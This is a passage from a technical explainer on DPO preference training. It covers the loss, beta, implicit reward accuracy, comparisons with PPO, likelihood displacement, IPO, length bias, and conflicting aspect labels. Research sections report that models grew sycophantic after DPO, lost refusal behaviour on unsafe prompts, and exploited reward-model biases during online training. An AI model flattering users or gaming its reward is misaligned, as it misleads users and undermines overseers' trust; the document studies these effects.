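| −5 | +5 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −5 | −15 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| +25 | −25 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts with both log-ratios at 0, so the first update gives all pairs the same weight. After that, training gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −5 and −15 give the same loss and weight as +5 and −5, even though in the first case both responses have become less likely.

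The weight also explains how training can recover a preference rate. Suppose 88% of labels favour one response and 12% favour the other. At a margin of 2, each majority label has a weight of 0.12 and each minority label a weight of 0.88. The total effects of the two groups cancel, so the margin stays at 2.

Without the weight, training would keep raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one with the same strength at every step. The loss would be $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which has no minimum because the log-probability of the rejected response can fall without limit. The reference model would also no longer affect training, since it enters the gradient only through the weight.

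Rafailov and colleagues tried this as a baseline, under the name "unlikelihood". The resulting model degenerated when asked to summarise Reddit posts, and the two outputs they print are mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They therefore left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. They present the failure as evidence that the weight matters. It suggests that training needs something to limit the updates, but not that the limit must take this particular form.

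### What beta does, and how it differs from a learning rate

The coefficient $\beta$ converts log-ratios into rewards, so it determines how far the probabilities must move to fit a given preference. A preference rate of 88% corresponds to a reward margin of 2, which requires the two log-ratios to differ by 20 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by 4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

The learning rate sets the size of each step but does not move the minimum of the loss, whereas $\beta$ does. The two are easy to confuse because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, halving $\beta$ has the same effect on the first update as halving the learning rate. The effects soon differ because $\beta$ also changes how quickly the weight in the gradient falls as the log-ratios separate. When the log-ratios differ by 10, the weight is 0.269 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.378 with $\beta = 0.05$, so it falls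 more slowly with the smaller $\beta$.

The optimizer weakens the resemblance further. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This largely cancels a constant factor in front of the gradient, so $\beta$ matters mainly through the weight.

The learning rate and the length of training can also affect how far the policy moves, because a pair with a single label has no margin at which the loss is lowest. Ranking accuracy seems less sensitive to these settings. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-7B, a Google model with 7 billion parameters, using twelve combinations of $\beta$ (0.03 or 0.1), learning rate and number of passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out pairs ranged only from 78.1% to 80.5%.

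### From pairs to a trained model

Ideally, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, and labellers pick the better one. But developers often prefer to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from a different model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO starts, to bring it closer to the model that produced the data. They did this for a dialogue dataset from Anthropic.

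Next, the reference model computes the log-probability of every chosen and rejected response once. Since its parameters never change, the developer can store the two log-probabilities for each pair and remove the model from memory.

In each training step, the policy processes a batch of pairs. The program sums the log-probabilities of the response tokens, combines them with the stored reference values to get the margins, and computes the loss. An ordinary gradient step then updates the policy. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 and $\beta = 0.1$, and raised the learning rate from zero to $10^{-6}$ over the first 150 steps. For summarisation they set $\beta$ to 0.5.

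Their code also returns the implicit rewards, so a developer can check how often the chosen response has the higher reward. Lin and colleagues used this accuracy on held-out pairs to choose their settings, which were two passes through the data and $\beta = 0.03$. They trained on about 100,000 samples from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the responses. They report that an explicit reward model took about 12 GPU-hours to train with 2 billion parameters and 36 with 7 billion. DPO took roughly twice as long because it made two passes instead of one.

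### How well does the implicit reward rank unseen responses?

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy can share a starting model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. The explicit model uses the network's internal representation of the text, while the implicit reward uses token probabilities. In most controlled tests, the explicit model ranks responses better.

Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on three preference datasets, starting from three language models and using three random seeds. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On five other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. For example, when Gemma-2B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, both scored 70.8% on held-out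 pairs, but on the other datasets the explicit model scored 64.1% and the implicit reward 59.7%.

Swamy and colleagues tried to find out which part of the implicit reward is responsible. They trained three scorers for summaries from the same checkpoint and data: an explicit reward model, a model that used the sum of its token log-probabilities without a reference model, and a DPO model. The explicit model predicted held-out preferences best and the DPO model worst. The order was the same when each scorer had to pick the best of many new summaries. (Leaving out the reference model from the start, as here, is different from removing it after DPO training, which makes the scores worse.)

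Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a good response is often easier than writing one, and that a policy has to learn the harder task. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that this can't explain the difference in ranking. A policy can learn to rank a correct answer above a wrong one by raising the correct answer's probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-16}$, and still never write it. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the policy used to compute the implicit reward produced no correct routes.

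Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so if training makes "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer, it has to make something else less likely. "Certainly" is an obvious candidate because it fits in the same place. An explicit reward model scores answers without this constraint, so if it represents the two answers similarly, raising one score also raises the other.

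To test this, Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked these sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. With only eight sentences in the training data, this is an extreme case. The gaps were smaller, though often still large, when Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real datasets:

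| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
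| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The wording explanation fits the results on paraphrases and on the second mathematics dataset, where the implicit reward did little better than guessing, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward was 10 points ahead on mathematics and code after training on chat. That lead may not be robust. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with Gemma-2B, also trained on UltraFeedback, and the explicit model led on reasoning by 83.0% to 71.7%. When they trained on user votes from Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward led by 73.6% to 62.0%.

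Comparisons of published models are more favourable to DPO. *RM-Bench* (2024) evaluated nearly 40 models on pairs with subtle differences in content and style, and found that DPO models did better than explicit reward models. However, published models can differ in training data and starting point, so this result is weaker evidence about the two ways of computing a reward.

A newer test, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), compares two models with the same base. Each prompt calls for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers, and the test checks whether a model ranks the matching response higher. The 8-billion-parameter explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family was right in 62.7% of pairs, and its DPO counterpart in 55.4%. Language models generated all the prompts and responses, so the figures may not hold for real users.

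A less accurate ranking can also lead to a worse policy if a developer uses it to label new data. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes several responses to each new prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on those pairs. Their starting policy, a Gemma-2B model already trained with ordinary DPO, won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. After two rounds with an explicit reward model, it won 13.9%. When its own implicit reward was used to pick the responses instead, it won only 11.1%.

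## How well does DPO work with a single criterion, and how does it fail?

A policy trained with DPO has to write good responses as well as rank them. Its responses are usually almost as good as those of a policy trained with reinforcement learning. DPO also has four known failures that can occur even when every label follows one criterion: preferred responses can become less likely, unanimous labels can cancel the effect of $\beta$, the result can depend on how often each pair appears in the data, and responses tend to grow longer.

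### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, the model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so the researchers knew the true reward and could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, evaluated every 100 steps, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the true reward. Both methods pursue the same objective, so PPO must have stopped short of the optimum. This suggests that DPO is easier to optimise, at least with a small model (GPT-2-large) and a simple task.

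The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6-billion-parameter model and human preference labels. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens). At high temperatures PPO could do as badly as the base model, while DPO was much less sensitive to temperature. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

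In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when it was also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47% of the time when it wasn't. A four-point gap between two methods is therefore smaller than the seven-point shift produced here by changing the judge's prompt.

The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses (HH-RLHF) and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for everyday use. Rafailov and colleagues used this best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO, because they found no prompt or temperature at which the public PPO model they tried beat the base model.

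### Later comparisons with reinforcement learning

In a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five datasets and evaluated the results on 11 benchmarks. The model's average score before preference training was 56.8. The last three columns below give PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Training data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
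|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on average with every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall. Its lead in coding was consistent. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe, DPO more so. PPO also led by 1.3 points in reasoning, perhaps because PPO-trained models more often wrote out their reasoning step by step. The data mattered much more than the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on 14 datasets, the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

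On small models, it is unclear whether DPO or PPO works better. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task. Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.33 before training, and rose to 6.45 with DPO and 6.36 with GRPO but fell to 6.23 with PPO. SmolLM-3B started at 4.84, and rose to 4.94 with PPO but fell to 4.70 with DPO and 4.69 with GRPO.

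The usual explanation for DPO's disadvantage is distribution shift. The pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, so the policy eventually generates responses unlike any in the data. Zeng and colleagues point out that RLHF scores the policy's current responses throughout training, using a reward model that can generalise beyond the labelled pairs.

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) follows this process on HH-RLHF, with GRPO as the reinforcement learning method. DPO had the higher win rate at a comparable KL divergence while the policies were close to the reference model. As they moved further away, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, whereas GRPO's kept rising over the range tested. DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving even as its responses got worse, so a developer who relied on that accuracy would have trained for too long. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a slight late decline in their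 dialogue test and asked whether it was due to over-optimisation. The newer result makes that explanation more plausible.

One remedy is online DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as similar to the iterative DPO that Lin and colleagues tested, except that it makes new pairs from the current policy at every training step. It again requires a reward model and slow sampling, but not PPO's value model. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Tang and colleagues argue that an offline algorithm with continuously updated data is in effect an online one. If so, part of DPO's disadvantage comes from old data rather than from the loss.

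Fresh data doesn't always help, however. *CroCo* (2026) compares offline and online DPO using the same external reward model. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The proposed explanation is that online training lets the policy exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of responses. Online DPO therefore needs a reward model that stays reliable as the policy changes.

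### Where developers use DPO now

DPO is now mostly used as a middle stage in training. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it as a typical part of post-training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, places preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, follow this order and use checkable tasks in the last stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines both. OLMo 3's preference data includes 125,000 pairs made without a judge. A 32-billion-parameter model writes the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. For another part of the data, GPT-4.1 judges responses from a pool of 23 open models.

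Through these shortcuts, a model can learn behaviour that nobody intended. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after the DPO stage and remained high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs from the large and small models led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. A pair labelled for general quality can differ in many other ways, and the DPO loss does not identify which difference the label was about.

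### Preferred responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both the preferred and the rejected response become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability must go to other responses. Displacement is benign if these are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

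In their simplest experiment, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless.

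This happens because a model scores each token by comparing the token's vector with a vector that represents the text so far. DPO moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common.

A made-up example with a single dimension, disagreement, shows the effect. Let "Never" have a value of 3, "No" 2 and "Yes" −2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is then −1, towards agreement. A step of size 1 in that direction changes each token's score by minus its value:

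| Token | Value | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 0.85 | −2 | 0.13 |
| Never | 3 | 0.05 | −3 | 0.003 |
| Yes | −2 | 0.10 | +2 | 0.86 |

"No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model now usually answers "Yes".

For longer responses, the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the two responses also matters. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the vectors for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in those with the lowest scores. The number of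 edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models respond twice to each unsafe prompt in a set, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs still lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

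Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, prevented the drop in refusal rates. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) worked better and raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Filtering this way discards most of the data, so it is practical only when pairs are plentiful.

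Yang and colleagues address a different problem by adding explicit constraints to the RLHF objective so that the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one. These constraints would not stop the shift to "Yes" in the example above, because "No" is more likely than "Never" both before and after the step.

The preferred response's probability can fall even when the policy is optimal. In the earlier example with three responses and $\beta = 1$, labellers prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ 73% of the time, yet the optimal policy lowers the probability of $y_2$ from 0.30 to 0.29 because $y_3$ is better still. With $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 0.16. Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement may often be benign, since DPO does improve general instruction following. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred responses lose probability on test data as well, and treats this as a threat to generalisation.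 But judging whether the fall is harmful also requires knowing which responses gained probability.

### Unanimous labels remove the restraint

The formula for the optimal policy raises the preference odds $p/(1-p)$ to the power $1/\beta$. If every labeller prefers one response, the odds are infinite, and they remain infinite after this step for any value of $\beta$. The optimal policy therefore never produces the rejected response, however strongly $\beta$ was meant to penalize moving away from the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to solve it.

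Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous, even though real preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B and three people label the pair, all three agree 52% of the time. With one label per pair, agreement is guaranteed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy with three possible responses on one label for each pair: A over B, B over C, and A over C. DPO drove the probability of A towards 1 at every KL penalty strength they tried.

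RLHF has the same problem in theory, since the reward model's loss also keeps falling as the gap between two rewards grows. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits such labels and gives finite rewards. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

IPO changes what the policy maximises. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred, which reward near-certainty heavily: going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the preference probability itself, minus the same KL penalty. Let $h$ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The IPO loss for a pair is then, up to a constant factor,

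$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The squared loss penalises a gap that is too large as well as one that is too small. Here are the values of $h$ that minimise each loss for a single pair with many labels and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Share of labels for the preferred response | Best $h$ under DPO | Best $h$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 88% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

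With IPO, a larger $\beta$ always keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In the three-response experiment, a strong penalty prevented the policy from always choosing A.

It is less clear how much this matters for language models. The experiments by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues have only three or four possible responses and no prompts, and they acknowledge that early stopping can limit the problem in DPO. In a language model, similar pairs with opposite labels can also keep the margins from growing. IPO sets a target for the gap between two log-ratios but not for their level. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so log-ratios of −2 and −7 meet it as well as +3 and −2 do. Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained on HH-RLHF with either method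 did markedly worse on tests of common sense and mathematics, which have little to do with the preference data.

### The result can depend on which pairs are in the data

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can make a policy worse than it was before training if the policy cannot represent the true reward. This can happen even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Their example uses the one-parameter policy described earlier, which gives responses A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so B is best. If most comparisons are between A and C, the labels mostly favour A, and DPO raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. The table shows the calculation for $\beta = 1$.

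| Pairs in the data | $\theta$ | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Only A with C | 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Only A with B | −0.5 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| (Best policy under the RLHF objective) | −1.0 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 |

Every label distribution is accurate, and only the mix of pairs differs. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so poor coverage does not explain the failure. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward, because it optimizes for the best available policy rather than the closest match to the rewards.

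Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to patterns that would not change the RLHF optimum near the reference model. In the example, A and B must receive the same number. Giving them 2.5 each and C 1 leaves −0.5 for A, +0.5 for B and 0 for C, which the policy can express. The result no longer depends on how often each pair appears. But the argument is accurate only when $\beta$ is large. With $\beta = 1$, this solution gives $\theta = -0.5$, which is better than the reference model but well short of the optimum.

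Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large improvement doesn't establish that misspecification limited DPO's accuracy, since AuxDPO's extra numbers could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels. It is also unknown how far a model with billions of parameters is from being able to express the rewards that matter.

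A more flexible policy would not always solve the problem. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, even for a policy that can represent any distribution, DPO's solution is independent of how the pairs are sampled only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, the mix of pairs determines which preference rates DPO fits best, however much data there is.

### Longer responses

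*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) found that DPO greatly exaggerates a small preference for length. Preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit data. Yet the models trained on these datasets wrote responses about twice as long on average, far longer than most of the examples.

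DPO's implicit reward showed little or no bias towards length on the training data. On responses that the trained policy wrote, however, length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in implicit reward. The bias therefore appeared mainly on responses outside the training data, which had no preference labels to correct it. Classical RLHF has a similar problem when a policy exploits its reward model, so DPO's long responses are not a reason to prefer RLHF.

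The repair is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward before deriving the loss. The derivation works as before, and the margin gains one extra term:

$$-\log \sigma\big(m_\theta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. If the chosen response is longer, the penalty implies that it must be better in other ways to have won, and the extra term accounts for part of the preference. The policy then has less to learn from the pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's weight in the first update falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

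With this term, the models' responses stayed much closer to their original length. Park and colleagues also compared models whose responses had the same average length, some because of the length penalty and others because of a high $\beta$. The models with the length penalty had higher win rates, by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long responses, but that bias cannot explain an improvement at equal average length.

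The length penalty also changed how training progressed. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of the first pass, when its responses were already almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. After that, only length and KL divergence increased. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with responses about half as long and less than 40% of the divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write at length, which raises its win rate with the judge, and then fails to learn subtler qualities. They tested only one model size and two datasets, and the method requires developers to know in advance which unwanted quality to penalise.

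## How often do aspect-specific preferences disagree?

Length is easy to measure, so a developer can correct for it without collecting new labels. For qualities such as truthfulness or harmlessness, a person or a model has to judge each response on each quality. In several public datasets with such labels, two aspects favour different responses in anywhere from under 3% to over 75% of pairs, but much of that range comes from how researchers chose the prompts, the aspects and the pairs to count.

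### Why label each aspect separately?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single* that people struggle to say consistently which of two responses is better overall, because they have different priorities and few responses are better in every way. Those priorities affect the answer less when the question is narrower, such as which response is more accurate. Labelling each aspect separately also lets a developer decide later how to balance them, which helps if priorities change, as they did between the training and evaluation of InstructGPT.

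There is little direct evidence that narrow labels are more consistent than overall ones. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed on which response was more helpful 62.39% of the time and on which was more harmless 60.91% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on overall rankings 72.6% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the BeaverTails responses all came from one weak model and may have been harder to rank. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether a single response was safe.

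Reward models provide some evidence that aspect labels are useful. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on the average of four aspect scores and another on a single overall score, and added the same other datasets to both. On a set of human comparisons that neither model had trained on, the first correctly predicted 65.2% of preferences and the second 62.0%. On three other datasets, their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. However, GPT-4 scored the aspects with four responses side by side but gave the overall scores one response at a time, which could also explain the difference.

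### How the datasets produce labels

| Dataset | Aspects | Labeller | Form of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Paid contractors | Scores from 0 to 4 |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Over 70 crowdworkers | Two separate rankings |

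Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback from 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored the responses using written criteria for every score and had to explain its scores.

*HelpSteer* (2023) describes a similar process with human raters, who also received criteria for every rating level. In the guidelines for its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), for example, a response scores 4 for helpfulness if it is completely aligned with the spirit of the request, and 2 if it helps partially but misses the overall goal.

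BeaverTails uses prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it raised no concern in any category. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response had to come above every unsafe one.

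PKU-SafeRLHF is a closely related dataset with the same two kinds of label. Some papers call its 10,000-pair version "BeaverTails-10K", which confuses the two datasets.

To convert the scores into preference pairs, each response is compared with every other response to the same prompt, so four responses make six pairs. On each aspect, the response with the higher score is preferred. A score of 5 against 4 gives the same label as 5 against 1. If the scores are equal, the pair has no label on that aspect.

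### Two meanings of conflict

Here are some invented scores for two responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, call a pair of responses conflicting if any two aspects favour different responses. By this definition, a pair is conflicting if response A wins on instruction-following and helpfulness, response B wins on truthfulness, and they tie on honesty. The same pair would not count as conflicting in a study of helpfulness and instruction-following alone.

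Zhang and colleagues instead compare one aspect with an overall judgement. If the overall judgement is the average score, A is better, and only the truthfulness label conflicts with that judgement. In their experiments, each pair keeps the label from only one randomly chosen aspect, so this pair would count as a conflict only if that aspect were truthfulness.

If two aspects favour different responses, at least one of them must disagree with any overall label that picks a winner. Even when all four UltraFeedback aspects favour the same response, the overall label can favour the other, because GPT-4 gave the overall scores separately from the aspect scores.

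### The measured rates

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It compares helpfulness with one other aspect at a time and counts only jointly labelled pairs, meaning those without a tie on either aspect. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the better of two Reddit summaries was also the longer one.

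| Dataset | Comparison | Conflict rate | Pairs counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (as "BeaverTails") | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 53.83% | Not stated (the dataset has 10,000) | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Any two of three aspects | 11.86% | Not stated | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Any two of four aspects | 15.89% | Not stated | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Any two of five aspects | 17.94% | Not stated | Li and colleagues |
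| UltraFeedback | One aspect, overall judgement | Nearly 30% | Not stated | Zhang and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries | Quality, brevity | 60% | 92,858 | Chen and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness | 2.7% | 21,184 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, coherence | 6.7% | 16,340 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, complexity | 20.2% | 11,256 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, verbosity | 22.6% | 15,663 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
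| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, concision | 77.4% | 15,663 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, instruction-following | 16.4% | 216,157 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, honesty | 18.1% | 182,000 | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, truthfulness | 19.2% | 164,654 | Tsoi and Dönmez |

### Why the rates are not comparable

If each aspect's preference were a coin flip, two aspects would conflict on 50% of pairs, and at least two of five aspects would conflict on 94%. The 17.94% rate for five HelpSteer aspects is therefore a sign of strong agreement. For two aspects, a rate above 50% means that they tend to oppose each other, but 53.83% is close to chance. That near-chance rate fits another result from Ji and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between a reward model's helpfulness scores and whether responses were safe.

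Ties also change the rates. Only 32% of HelpSteer's 48,888 training pairs have a label on both helpfulness and verbosity, so the 22.6% conflict rate for those two aspects amounts to about 7% of all pairs. Among jointly labelled pairs in UltraFeedback, helpfulness conflicts most often with truthfulness and least often with instruction-following. As a share of all 345,414 training pairs, however, conflicts with instruction-following are more common (10.3%) than conflicts with truthfulness (9.2%), because truthfulness has more ties.

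The two sets of HelpSteer figures also look inconsistent. Li and colleagues found a conflict between at least two of the five aspects on 17.94% of pairs, while Tsoi and Dönmez found a conflict between helpfulness and verbosity on 22.6%. Helpfulness and verbosity are two of the five aspects, so the five-aspect rate could be lower only if the researchers counted different pairs. Li and colleagues may have included ties in the total, or left out long responses, as they did when preparing HelpSteer for training. When Tsoi and Dönmez left out pairs longer than 512 tokens, about two thirds of the data, their rate fell to 15.9%.

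The highest rate in the table depends on whether a developer wants more or less verbose responses. HelpSteer's verbosity score measures how long and detailed a response is. It conflicts with helpfulness on 22.6% of the 15,663 pairs if more verbosity is better, and on the remaining 77.4% if less is better, because reversing the preference swaps agreements and conflicts.

Similarly, the 60% conflict rate for Reddit summaries mostly reflects length. Chen and colleagues automatically labelled the shorter summary as the winner on brevity, so a conflict means that people preferred the longer one. The quality label is also an overall judgement of coherence, accuracy and coverage.

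Researchers can also set the conflict rate themselves. Zhang and colleagues built three versions of their UltraFeedback data, with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, by keeping the same responses and changing how often each aspect supplied the label.

### Where the disagreement comes from

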